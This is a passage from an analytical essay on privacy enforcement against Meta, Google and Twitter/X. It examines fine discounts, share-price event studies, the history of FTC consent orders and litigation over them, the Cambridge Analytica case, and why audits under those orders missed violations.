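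Italian law lets a company end a dispute by obeying the authority's order and paying half the fine within the time allowed for appeal, normally thirty days. Meta could close its case this way for about €402.5 million. The discount halves the punishment, but it brings the money in years earlier and, more importantly, companies get it only if they change the practice they were fined for.

The three American settlements in the table avoid litigation over the fine but don't always bring quick payment. Meta, for example, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. The cases also started late. Facebook introduced its face-recognition feature in 2011, thirteen years before the settlement, and shut it down in 2021. The penalty therefore couldn't stop the practice, although it could discourage Meta from reviving it.

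### What share prices can and cannot reveal

A modest or late fine could still be a strong deterrent if investors punish companies for privacy violations. Researchers look for this with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after a news event with the change expected from the overall market's movement. The difference is called the abnormal return.

Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, applied this method to 25 announcements of fines, mostly on European companies. They found an average abnormal return of about −1% up to three days after the news. In almost all cases, the company lost far more in market value than it was fined. At a 1% loss, a company worth €20 billion would lose €200 million, even if the fine were only €5 million.

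The result suggests that investors expect other costs, such as lost customers, lawsuits or the end of a profitable practice. But 25 events is a small sample. Suppose that unrelated news typically moves each share by 2.5 percentage points over the same few days. Averaging 25 companies would reduce the typical error to 0.5 points, so an observed fall of 1% would be compatible with a true fall of anywhere between almost nothing and about 2%. The method also misses any earlier loss, for example when journalists first exposed the violation, and does not show whether the shares later recovered.

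One company's share price on one day is much weaker evidence. Meta's shares on October 21, 2026 are an example. News of the New Mexico award was out by 1:18 p.m. in New York, the time stamp on Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). The stock market closed at 4 p.m., and Meta then published its quarterly results. Its shares ended the regular session up 0.47% and rose about 6.7% in after-hours trading, according to 정 (2026) in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*. CNN, reporting at a different time that evening, put the after-hours rise at more than 3%.

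The evening's rise came after Meta reported higher revenue than analysts expected and forecast a range for the next quarter that was mostly above their expectations too. It cannot have been a reaction to the award, which investors had known about for hours. At the market value of $1.46 trillion that Hong gave in August, a rise of 6.7% is worth almost $100 billion, about four times the award.

The small rise during the day is not much more informative. Investors were trading ahead of the results, and Meta's shares can easily move 2% on an ordinary day, which changes the company's market value by more than the whole award. The analyst Gil Luria thought the ruling was costly but unlikely to affect Meta's value, because the company would probably keep appealing.

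Investors had also known since the verdict on September 25 that a large penalty was coming, and since the hearing on October 1 what each side wanted. Only the difference between the award and their expectations was news. If they had expected $30 billion on average, an award of $25 billion would have been $5 billion less than expected, and the shares could have risen by about a third of one percent even though the penalty was one of the largest in American history.

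## Facebook and Meta under FTC orders, 2012 to 2026

The FTC put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012, replaced it with a stricter one in 2020, and proposed tightening the 2020 order in 2023. Supporters of long supervision predict that a company under an order will seldom repeat the violation that led to it. The record of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is the best-documented test of that prediction, though it covers only one company and much of the evidence is secret.

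### The promises of 2012

The 2012 complaint alleged that Facebook told people they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), Facebook misled users about how much it shared with advertisers and outside app developers and what it did to check the developers' privacy practices. Facebook also told users that nobody could see their photos and videos after they deleted their accounts, but people still could.

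Facebook denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. It agreed not to misrepresent these matters and to run a privacy program reasonably designed to address the risks of its current and future products. The accounting firm PwC reviewed that program and repeatedly gave it clean reports, as the Daily Herald noted.

David Vladeck, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau during the investigation, expected Facebook to hire more privacy staff. Frontline's *Flashback Inside Facebook's First Tangle with the FTC* contrasts this with the account of Sandy Parakilas, a former operations manager who was put in charge of privacy problems on the app platform nine months into a first job in technology. Parakilas recalled that senior executives who heard about the risks were more interested in growth. Facebook replied that it had large teams working on privacy. Parakilas left in 2012, so this account describes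 the company the order was meant to change and doesn't show the order's later effects.

### How friends' data reached Cambridge Analytica

Facebook let outside developers build games, quizzes and other apps on its network. When someone installed an app, the developer could ask for data about that person and their friends, even if the friends had not installed the app or agreed to anything. If people restricted a profile detail to friends, the apps those friends used could still get it unless they found a separate settings page and opted out.

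Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to collect data on the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that Kogan had obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, which worked on American election campaigns. Facebook's rules at the time allowed the app to collect friends' data but not to pass it on.

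The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had done so. Facebook, still under the 2012 order, did not notify the people affected until April 2018, after further press reports had caused a scandal.

The FTC investigated, and in July 2019 the Justice Department sued on its behalf. The complaint alleged that Facebook had broken the order's ban on misrepresentation and its requirement to run an adequate privacy program, but not that losing 87 million people's data was itself a violation. Facebook's settings allegedly misled users about what their friends' apps could collect. Facebook had promised in 2014 to stop giving developers data about users' friends, but according to the Justice Department, some developers kept their access until June 2018. The company also allegedly went easier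 on developers who broke its rules if they brought in a lot of revenue.

The FTC also charged that Facebook implied users could turn on face recognition when it was already on by default, and that it targeted advertising using phone numbers people had given for security.

This is close to the worst possible result for the theory of supervision. The FTC had already accused Facebook in 2012 of misleading users about what app developers received, and it later alleged that the company kept doing so for years while it had a privacy program and passed its assessments. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the new allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. But the company's 2014 promise shows it knew the feature was a problem, and it took four more years to close the feature completely.

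### The settlement of 2019

Facebook and the government settled at once, in two parts that have since caused a great deal of litigation. The first was a court order, which Judge Timothy Kelly entered on April 23, 2020, requiring Facebook to pay $5 billion and let the FTC reopen the 2012 case. The second was an attachment containing the new privacy duties, which the FTC issued as its own order four days later.

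Several of these duties respond to the scandal. Under the FTC's order, each outside developer must certify every year what it uses each type of data for, and Facebook must cut off its access to any type it does not account for. A dishonest developer could still certify falsely, as Kogan and Cambridge Analytica in effect did when they said they had deleted the data. Facebook's duty to monitor developers with scans, manual reviews and tests is therefore more useful. When Facebook catches a developer breaking the rules, it may consider only the seriousness of the violation, the developer's malice or history, and the law, which rules out considering revenue.

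The order still allows a person's data to be shared through friends, because its consent rule does not cover sharing that another authorised user starts, unless it materially exceeds the person's settings. Much therefore still depends on whether people understand their settings.

Other clauses prevent Zuckerberg from firing compliance officers for objecting, a protection the 2012 order did not offer. The board's privacy committee approves these officers, and according to the FTC (2019), only that committee can remove them. A separate committee of independent directors chooses the privacy committee's members. Facebook also had to change its charter's rules on removing directors, because Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholder votes.

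Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Both thought it would not deter Facebook or fix the causes of the violations. Chopra objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and that its business model still rewarded collection. Slaughter would have preferred to sue both the company and Zuckerberg. They also criticised the settlement for ending all claims that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, and all consumer protection claims that the FTC knew of by that date.

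The three commissioners in the majority replied that no judge was likely to impose a penalty near $5 billion. They also argued that the FTC Act, then more than a century old, did not give them authority to restrict how much data a company collects and sells, and that Congress should decide this. If they were right, Chopra was blaming the settlement for a gap in the law. Kelly had some sympathy with that view, and wrote when approving the settlement that the allegations raised doubts about whether the law was adequate.

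### What the first assessor found

The consulting firm Protiviti replaced PwC as assessor and examined the new privacy program's first six months, which ended in April 2021. Swift obtained part of the 230-page report through a public records request and described it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (2021). Protiviti found that "the key foundational elements necessary for an effective program are now in place", but that "substantial additional work is required". It wanted the privacy department to become more independent of the product teams and to set standards for them.

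Facebook (2021) described the report more warmly in its covering letter to the FTC, saying that it "confirms that the Order constituted a watershed moment". The letter also contains some concrete facts, for instance that the board's privacy committee met the assessor four times in six months. In a public post, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, Protti (2021), wrote that thousands of people across the company were working on privacy projects.

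Facebook had also decided to rebuild its program from scratch. One person involved told Swift that the company had taken "everything down to the studs". This is good evidence that the second order changed the organisation, but it also reflects poorly on the program Facebook had run for seven years under the first order.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were, since the numbers of privacy staff and safeguards and nearly all the specific weaknesses are blacked out. Swift explains that a 2019 Supreme Court decision made it much easier for companies to keep such information secret, because the FTC has to accept a company's claim that it treats the information as private unless the agency can show otherwise.

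### The proposal of 2023

On May 3, 2023, the FTC ordered Meta to explain why the agency should not tighten the 2020 order. The FTC alleged that Meta's privacy program had been ineffective, that Meta had misled users about what old apps could access, and that its Messenger Kids app had let children talk to people their parents had not approved.

The best-known change would bar Meta from making money from data collected from users while they were under 18, even after they turned 18. Meta could use the data to provide its services and keep them secure, but not to target advertising. The FTC had already regulated what Meta said and how it managed risk, but this was its first attempt to limit what Meta earned from personal data.

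| | 2012 order | 2020 order | 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | $5 billion | None |
| New products | General duty to address privacy risks | Written privacy review before launch | No launch until the assessor confirms that the program has no material gaps |
| Outside apps | No false claims about their access | Annual certification and monitoring | Closer monitoring of riskier developers |
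| Data on minors | No special rule | Written report on products aimed at minors | No profit from the data |

The rule on new products could matter even more than the ban. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* called it extraordinary because it would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In a company as large as Meta, a careful assessor will nearly always find some weakness, so the rule's effect would depend on which weaknesses count as material. The rule would also put the assessor under great pressure, since a single finding could delay products worth billions.

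Courthouse News reports that the commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the process, but that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted whether the alleged violations were connected closely enough to the ban on profiting from minors' data. His doubt seems justified, because two of the three allegations concern programming errors, and neither involved advertising to teenagers. Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, called the proposal a "political stunt", according to JD Supra's *In this corner, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2023).

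### Two programming errors

The first error arose from a promise Zuckerberg made in March 2018, at the height of the scandal. He said Facebook would turn off an app's access to a person's information if that person had not used the app for three months. Engineers built the feature in about three weeks, and one of them described it as "2 years worth of changes".

The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* explains what went wrong. Suppose Ann stops playing a game and her friend Ben continues. After 90 days, Facebook's software blocked the game's requests through Ann's account. But the game could still request Ann's birthday through Ben's account, because the software then checked only whether Ben was still playing. Apps obtained private information about 17.4 million inactive users this way. For most of them, it was information that rarely changes, such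 as a birthday or home town, which the app may already have had. But apps also received private photos from about 96,000 people and friends lists from about 49,000.

Facebook had introduced the feature because of Cambridge Analytica, and it failed in the same situation, when an app requested one person's data through a friend. This error was less serious because Ann had at least once agreed to let the game see her information, but it lasted more than two years. The engineers had not tested whether the check worked for requests made through friends.

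Facebook promised that parents would approve every contact in Messenger Kids, its app for children under 13. When a child started a group chat with two friends on an Android device, the software checked that each was an approved contact of the first child, but not that the two were approved contacts of each other. As a result, more than 5,600 children could exchange texts with unapproved contacts. Similar errors affected video calls. Facebook discovered the problem when an employee noticed that his child was talking to someone he had not approved.

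Facebook's response to both errors was better than its conduct in 2015. It fixed the group chat error within a day. An engineer found the error with old apps on June 16, 2020, and the company told the FTC on June 29 and the public on July 1. After the Cambridge Analytica transfer, the people affected had waited more than two years to be told. Supporters of supervision predict this kind of prompt reporting, but they would also expect a company to find problems by looking for them, and Facebook found both errors largely by luck.

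### Is a program with gaps a failure?

In its formal reply, Meta (2024) said it had invested billions of dollars in the privacy program and employed thousands of people on it. In its next report, in 2023, Protiviti had found that most of the weaknesses of 2021 were gone, and it had since confirmed that Meta had dealt with the rest. The FTC made its proposal only hours before its staff were due to hear about those newer findings.

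Meta added that many of the gaps concerned standards it had set for itself. For example, the order requires privacy training for employees, but Meta said it had also trained interns and temporary workers, and that the FTC then criticised the company because many of them had not finished. If that is accurate, Meta would have looked better had it attempted less. Meta also submitted a report from Larry Thompson, who had monitored Volkswagen's compliance for the Justice Department. He argued that an assessor who finds no gaps is more worrying than one who finds several. Meta presumably paid for this opinion, but it is sensible, and it applies to PwC's clean reports on the first program.

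Meta and the FTC disagree about what the order legally requires. It calls for a program that "protects the privacy, confidentiality, and Integrity" of users' information, then lists the required parts. Meta reads the list as a complete definition, so that a company with all the parts has complied. The FTC thinks the program also has to work. The order's wording favours the FTC, because the list begins with "at a minimum", which Meta's summary of the passage leaves out.

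Privacy groups took the FTC's side. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* argued that the law required Meta to establish an effective program, not just try to. The letter goes too far when it says that the assessor described widespread violations, since the published parts of the assessor's report describe gaps and weaknesses. Meta stressed that the FTC had identified no harm to any user. But most of the FTC's findings are blacked out, so the public can check neither that claim nor the FTC's claim of substantial risks.

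### Three and a half years in court

Meta argued that the FTC could not change the order without Meta's consent, and asked Kelly, the judge who had entered the settlement, to stop the agency. Kelly refused in November 2023. He concluded that he had no jurisdiction over the dispute because the attached privacy duties were not part of the court's order, which required Meta to pay and to let the FTC reopen the old case.

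Two days later, Meta filed a separate lawsuit arguing that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional, partly because the agency would act as both prosecutor and judge. A second judge, Randolph Moss, declined to halt the procedure in March 2024, and an appeals court agreed that none of Meta's constitutional arguments was likely to succeed under existing precedent.

Meanwhile the FTC considered whether it had the power to change the 2020 order. Facebook had expressly agreed in 2012 that the FTC could change that year's order in the same way as any other, but Meta argued that the 2020 order has no such clause. In January 2025 the FTC decided that it did have the power, unless the courts ruled otherwise.

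On May 16, 2025, the appeals court reversed Kelly's decision. It held that he did have jurisdiction because the settlement kept his court in charge of interpreting, modifying and enforcing its terms, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). The ruling let Meta make its case in court, but did not decide whether the FTC may change the order or whether the proposed changes are justified.

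Meta then renewed its request. The government opposed it in April 2026, so the case had continued under a new administration. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) quotes the government's argument that Meta had negotiated the settlement when the law already allowed the FTC to modify its own orders. At a hearing on November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer said the court alone had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

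The 2020 order is still in force, but none of the proposed protections is. A user who was fifteen when the FTC announced its plan is now an adult. If Kelly rules for the FTC, the agency still has to decide the disputed facts, and Meta can then appeal. Correcting a weak order may therefore take an agency longer than the problem lasts. This gives some support to Chopra and Slaughter, who wanted stronger terms at the start, when Facebook was eager to settle.

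### What people inside the company have said

Many of the order's duties assume that Meta can tell where a piece of data came from and what its systems do with it. In a 2021 internal document, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team questioned this, comparing the data to ink poured into a lake. They wrote that the company did not have enough control over how its systems used data to promise confidently that it would not use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose. The news site Motherboard published the document in April 2022.

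The company replied that the document did not describe all its processes and controls, and so did not show that the company was breaking privacy rules. The engineers were asking for a large investment, which gave them a reason to make the problem sound serious. But other evidence supports their account. The FTC's findings quote a witness on how hard it is to be sure that a feature never used certain data: "you kind of need to make your way down the long tail of things". At a hearing in the users' class action over Cambridge Analytica, two Facebook engineers said no single person could say where the company kept all of one user's data.

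The 2020 order bans Facebook from using security phone numbers for advertising, but the ban covers only numbers that Facebook "has identified through its source tagging system" as having come from security features. It does not apply to a number the system failed to label. Meta has since described new software that follows data through its systems and blocks forbidden uses. If the software works across the whole company, it would be a more important change than another layer of review, but outsiders cannot test whether it does.

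In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, such as contact details and profile photos, and could copy it without leaving a trace. He also claimed that Meta dismissed him for raising this with senior executives, including Zuckerberg. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. The Labor Department had earlier rejected his retaliation complaint.

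Baig's claims remain allegations in an employment dispute, but they would be serious if a court found them true. The 2020 order expressly covers WhatsApp's privacy program and limits access to tables of personal information to employees with a business need. Baig describes the period from 2021 on, which is also when Meta says its program matured. Both accounts could be partly right, since a program can improve overall and still miss one large team.

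### The directors' settlement

Meta's shareholders also sued Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other current and former directors and officers in Delaware, claiming that they had allowed Facebook to violate the 2012 order. It was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. They wanted the defendants to pay the company more than $8 billion, including the $5 billion that Facebook had paid the FTC.

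The shareholders also alleged that Facebook had agreed to overpay the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being named personally. The defendants denied it, and Jeffrey Zients, a former director who had voted for the settlement, testified that protecting Zuckerberg was not the reason. If the shareholders were right, part of the $5 billion was paid to protect Zuckerberg, and the size of the penalty is weaker evidence of how strongly it was meant to deter the company.

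The trial opened in July 2025 and ended on its second day, when the parties settled. In November they disclosed the amount, $190 million, subject to the court's approval. That is less than 4% of what the company had paid the FTC, and directors' insurance usually covers such sums, so the individuals may have lost little or nothing. The settlement came days before Zuckerberg was due to testify under oath about what he knew while the 2012 order was in force.

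## Google and Twitter/X under FTC orders

Google and Twitter both came under FTC orders in 2011, a year before Facebook, and both later paid a penalty for violating their orders. Meta's record is therefore not unusual among the largest American technology companies. A violation is much stronger evidence that an order failed if the company repeated the practice that led to the order than if it did something quite different that a broad clause also covers.

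### Google, from Buzz to Safari

In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built into its email service, Gmail. Buzz gave people a starting list of contacts drawn from those they emailed most. Strangers could often see this list, which might include a doctor or a former partner. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google broke this promise, and that Buzz included some people who had declined to join.

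The FTC's order against Google became final in October 2011 and imposed no fine. It was the first FTC order to require a comprehensive privacy program. It also barred Google from misrepresenting how much control users had over the collection of their data.

According to the FTC, Google soon violated that clause. Cookies are small files that let a company recognise the same browser on different websites, and Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertising companies' cookies by default. Google told Safari users that this setting had the same effect as opting out of its advertising cookies, so they didn't need to opt out. But Safari accepted cookies from a company if the user had submitted a form to it. Google's code put an invisible form in some advertisements and submitted it automatically. Once Safari had accepted one cookie this way, it also accepted Google's tracking cookies, which Google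 said it had not intended.

Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, discovered the code, and the Wall Street Journal reported it in February 2012. Google agreed in August to pay $22.5 million, without admitting a violation. This was then the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order, but it equalled about five hours of Google's revenue. The settlement came unusually fast, about six months after the exposure, so the case is a fair test of quick punishment with a very small fine.

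### Settings that stopped less than users expected

Google told users on a help page that it no longer stored the places they went once they turned off a setting called Location History. In August 2018 the Associated Press reported that a second setting, Web & App Activity, still saved locations when people used services such as search or maps. This second setting was on by default. Google settled with Arizona, a group of 40 states, and California over location tracking in 2022 and 2023 for a total of about $570 million. Its $1.375 billion settlement with Texas in 2025 was also partly about location tracking.

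Turning off Web & App Activity did not stop all collection either. Many apps from other companies contain Google software that reports how people use the apps, and Google kept receiving those reports. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that this had invaded the privacy of about 98 million people and awarded them $425.7 million, or a little over $4 each. The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion. Google argued that the data did not identify anyone and said it would appeal. In early 2026 the judge refused to add $2.36 billion of Google's profits to the award or to order Google to stop the collection.

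The Safari, location and activity cases resemble each other more than any of them resembles Buzz. In each, Google allegedly told people that a setting would prevent data collection that in fact continued. The 2011 order prohibits this kind of statement, but states and private lawyers brought the location and activity cases under other laws. An official count of order violations would therefore include Safari but not the other two. It would also omit Google's settlement over children's data on YouTube and its French cookie fines, which is more reasonable because those cases concerned different duties.

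### Twitter's passwords and phone numbers

Twitter's first FTC order, in 2011, concerned security breaches by hackers and required no payment. In 2009 an intruder had guessed an employee's weak password, gained administrative control of the service and sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The order barred Twitter for twenty years from misleading users about how it protected their private information, and required an outside audit every other year for ten years, according to Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*.

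From May 2013, two years into the order, until September 2019, Twitter used phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts to target advertising. Advertisers uploaded customer lists, and Twitter matched them against these details to decide who saw which advertisement, without giving the details to the advertisers. The practice affected more than 140 million people. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about $1 per person affected.

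The practice had little in common with the hacking that led to the first order. The FTC charged Twitter under the order's clause on misrepresentation, because it had asked for phone numbers for one purpose and used them for another. The 2011 order required an information security program, so an assessor had more reason to test the defences against intruders than to check what the advertising team was doing. The practice still continued for more than six years while the FTC was supervising Twitter.

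Twitter found the problem itself and disclosed it in October 2019, after the FTC had accused Facebook of the same practice that July. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with Solove and Hartzog's claim that privacy lawyers study other companies' settlements.

Twitter's new order copied much of Facebook's, including the advertising clause, which protects only phone numbers collected for security before the order took effect. It also required Twitter to offer a secure login that doesn't require a phone number. This may protect users better than the advertising clause, because they can secure their accounts without giving Twitter a number it could misuse.

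### The hack of 2020 and Zatko's complaint

The closest repeat of Twitter's original failure led to no FTC penalty. In July 2020, hackers phoned Twitter employees, tricked some of them into giving up their login details, and used the company's internal tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others for a Bitcoin scam. The hackers again exploited employees' access to powerful tools, more than nine years after an FTC order meant to secure those tools. The FTC's 2022 complaint did not charge Twitter over the attack.

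Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security expert, a few months after the hack and dismissed him in January 2022. In a whistleblower complaint made public that August, Zatko claimed that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and that about half its employees could reach live systems holding user data. He told Congress that the platform was a "ticking bomb of security vulnerabilities", according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Twitter replied that the complaint was full of inaccuracies and that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance.

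No public finding has settled who was right. Zatko had been dismissed, which gave him a motive to describe the company harshly, but his account of overly broad access fits how the 2020 hackers got in. If he was right, Twitter's use of the phone numbers was only one part of a larger failure, and the part the FTC could most easily prove because Twitter had already admitted it.

### Employees who refused an instruction

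Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022. Within weeks he invited several writers to examine the company's records for the "Twitter Files", a series of stories about its earlier decisions to remove or limit posts. The FTC investigated allegations that he told employees to give the writers "full access to everything".

In February 2024, FTC chair Lina Khan wrote in a letter to House Republicans that Musk had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order, but that longtime security staff had stepped in. Employees searched the systems for the writers instead of giving them direct access, and the FTC found no evidence of a violation, according to the Sun Journal.

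Bloomberg News describes sworn accounts from two of the employees, Andrew Sayler, a director of security engineering, and Seth Wilson, another senior security official. Both said they declined to give the journalist Bari Weiss direct access. Wilson said they created a "safer alternative" that exposed no user information.

This is the best evidence in the three companies' records that an order can constrain a company through its own employees. A new owner had complete control, but employees who knew the order changed how the company carried out his instruction, and users' private data stayed protected. Ayres and Braithwaite would predict this result. The employees also had personal reasons to refuse, since a jury had convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a hack only weeks before Musk's takeover.

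Good security engineers might have refused to let outsiders browse private messages even without an order. Khan was defending an investigation that Republicans had called harassment, so she had an interest in showing that it was justified, but the sworn accounts are independent of her letter.

The order did less to stop Twitter Blue, a paid service that gave subscribers the check mark previously reserved for verified accounts. The chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said it launched without the usual privacy and security review. Sayler said Musk ignored warnings that people would use it to impersonate others, which they did. Kieran, the security chief Lea Kissner and the head of compliance all resigned in November 2022, and Sayler left in December.

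The dates may explain why the launch did not lead to a charge. The order gave Twitter 180 days, until November 22, 2022, to set up its new program, and Twitter Blue launched on November 9, so the full duty to review new products had probably not yet begun. The episode also shows how much this kind of protection depends on particular people. The order requires the company to name someone to run its privacy program, but it can't ensure that this person will be willing to argue with the owner, and about two-thirds of Twitter's employees left after the takeover.

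### X's petition to end its order

X first asked a court to release it from its privacy duties. In November 2023, Judge Thomas Hixson said the court "lacks the power" to do so because those duties are in an FTC administrative order, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), filed on May 15, X Corp. asks the FTC to cancel the order, which runs until 2042, or to end it by December 31, 2026.

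X relies on Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, the same power the FTC is using to try to tighten Meta's order. X distinguished the two cases by pointing out that Twitter disclosed its own violation and then changed owners, whereas the FTC accuses Meta of repeatedly breaking its promises.

X mainly argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists, because everyone responsible for the violation has left. But the order binds Twitter's "successors and assigns", and X had described itself in the court case as Twitter's successor. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Democratic senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden objected that X's argument would let any company escape an order by changing its name. X cited a 1995 decision that freed DC Comics from an order against its predecessor. Fifteen advocacy groups replied, in a comment published by Check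 My Ads (2026), that the FTC had ended that order because it was 35 years old.

The change of staff is also a weak argument, because the people who left include those who ran the privacy program and those who resisted Musk's instructions. X has better evidence in its latest assessment, in which the consulting firm FTI found that the company had implemented the required program. X says FTI found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025, but many of the details are redacted in the public version of the petition. As the advocacy groups point out, X also built the program while the order required it, so the program's quality does not show what X would do without the order.

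X also argues that a court has rejected the basis of the FTC's case. In January 2026 a California appeals court held that Twitter's privacy policy clearly disclosed that the company used contact details for advertising. The state's supreme court has agreed to review the case, though X says the review covers only who may sue. The advocacy groups answer that the FTC asks whether the request for a phone number misled a reasonable person at that moment, whatever the privacy policy said. That test is more realistic, because people securing an account read the request on the screen but rarely read the privacy policy.

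### What the order costs, and whether it threatens speech

X says compliance since 2022 has cost it $15.6 million in legal and auditor fees, plus about 13,000 hours of staff time, which it values at $1 million. The total averages about $4 million a year. At that rate, 20 years of compliance would cost about $41 million in present value at a discount rate of 8%, roughly a quarter of the 2022 penalty.

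X also says the order takes engineers away from AI work. But 13,000 hours over four years is less than two full-time employees would work in that time. If that really covers everything the order requires, the written reviews of new products must be very brief. More likely, X left out much of the routine work, or would do it anyway under other privacy laws. Either way, the figures are not evidence that the order holds back X's AI development.

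The free speech argument is more serious. In December 2022 the FTC asked the company to identify every journalist with access to its internal records and explain why it had granted that access. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a conservative group, warned that governments could use such orders to suppress speech. Thirteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, also back X and say the FTC's inquiries had nothing to do with privacy, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*.

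That goes too far, since the journalists might have seen users' private messages, and the order requires the company to track outsiders' access to data. But the FTC could have asked what the journalists could see without asking about the purpose of their work. An assessor at the accounting firm EY, which gave up the job of assessing the company in early 2023, also testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the outcome before the review started. Limiting what the agency can demand would address both complaints better than ending the order.

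EFF, a digital rights group that signed the advocacy groups' comment, argues that X's move into AI calls for more supervision, partly because X trained its model Grok on users' data without meaningful consent. Some lawyers would rather change the FTC's twenty-year default term for orders for every company. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, says the FTC has not seriously reconsidered that default in decades. A shorter standard term would be fairer than an exception for one company. But Twitter's violation began only in the third year of its first order and came to light in the ninth, so a five-year order would have expired before anyone outside the company knew about it.

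The FTC received nearly 80 comments on X's petition over its privacy order, according to MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026). The FTC Act requires the agency to answer such a petition within 120 days, in this case by mid-September, but no decision had been reported by early December.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the life of an order

While the FTC was still collecting comments, the Supreme Court changed who controls the agency. Congress had allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who had voted against the Facebook settlement in 2019, without claiming any of these grounds. Slaughter sued, and the Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. According to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent'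 FTC*, commissioners no longer work at a distance from presidential authority.

The ruling doesn't cancel any orders, but the president can now fire commissioners if he disagrees with their decisions about whether to enforce them. Commissioners from both parties approved Twitter's 2022 order by 4–0. X addressed its petition to the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, and cited the president's AI plan, which directs the FTC to seek changes to orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC has already cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on similar grounds.

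A twenty-year order signed in 2022 spans five presidential elections. If there were a 20% chance after each that the new administration would cancel the order or stop enforcing it, the order would have about a one in three chance of lasting its full term. The 20% is hypothetical, but managers will make some estimate of this kind, and the less likely they think the order is to last, the less reason they have to build a lasting privacy program. They may see friendship with the president's party as a cheaper way to reduce the risk of a penalty.

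The ruling also strengthens X's own warning. A president who can direct the FTC to drop an order can also direct it to send repeated demands to a hostile company. X could face such demands under any future administration that disliked it.

Court orders may last longer, because a judge has to approve changes to them. If Meta wins its dispute over who controls its 2020 settlement, a later FTC could not loosen the privacy duties on its own either. Even then, a judge normally acts on a violation of these orders only when the government brings it to court.

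### When the companies under orders are also the most closely watched

All three companies paid a penalty for breaking their first order, Google after ten months, Facebook after about seven years and Twitter after eleven. Supervision also makes violations easier to find, so these penalties do not by themselves show that orders fail. X has to report any exposure of 250 or more users' data within thirty days, and the FTC can demand documents from it without going to court. In the two years or so before the 2022 settlement, the agency sent Twitter about 15 demand letters. It sent 16 in the eight and a half months after Musk's takeover, according to Fortune (2023), about three times the earlier rate.

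Suppose a company without an order commits four violations in ten years and the authorities discover 10% of them. A similar company under an order commits only two, because the order works, but the authorities discover half. On average, the public record would show 0.4 violations for the first company and one for the second. The company under the order would have two and a half times as many violations on record, even though it committed half as many.

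The comparison has other problems too. The FTC put these companies under orders because they had already done something wrong, and they have so many users and products that even a careful company of their size would have more failures than most. The law adds to the difference, because the same broken promise can bring a penalty for a company under an order but no fine for a first offender. However, a company usually gets an order after an especially bad period, so some improvement would probably follow anyway, which biases the comparison in favor of orders.

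However, closer watching explains less about the violations in these cases. A university researcher exposed the Safari cookies, and journalists exposed Google's location tracking and the transfer of Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica. Twitter itself disclosed its use of security phone numbers. No assessment under an FTC order is known to have uncovered any of these violations. Journalists and researchers would have paid more attention to these companies even without the orders, because the companies are famous.

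Closer scrutiny also cannot explain why some violations lasted so long, because it should get them noticed sooner. Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising for more than six years under its first order, and Facebook allegedly misled users about their friends' apps for most of the time its own first order was in force. It is hard to tell from the number of repeat violations whether an order reduced them, but years of undetected misuse are good evidence that the supervision was weak.

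## What audits detect and what they miss

No assessment is known to have uncovered the violations at Facebook, Google or Twitter, and much of that failure comes from how companies and assessors produce the reports.

### How an assessment is made

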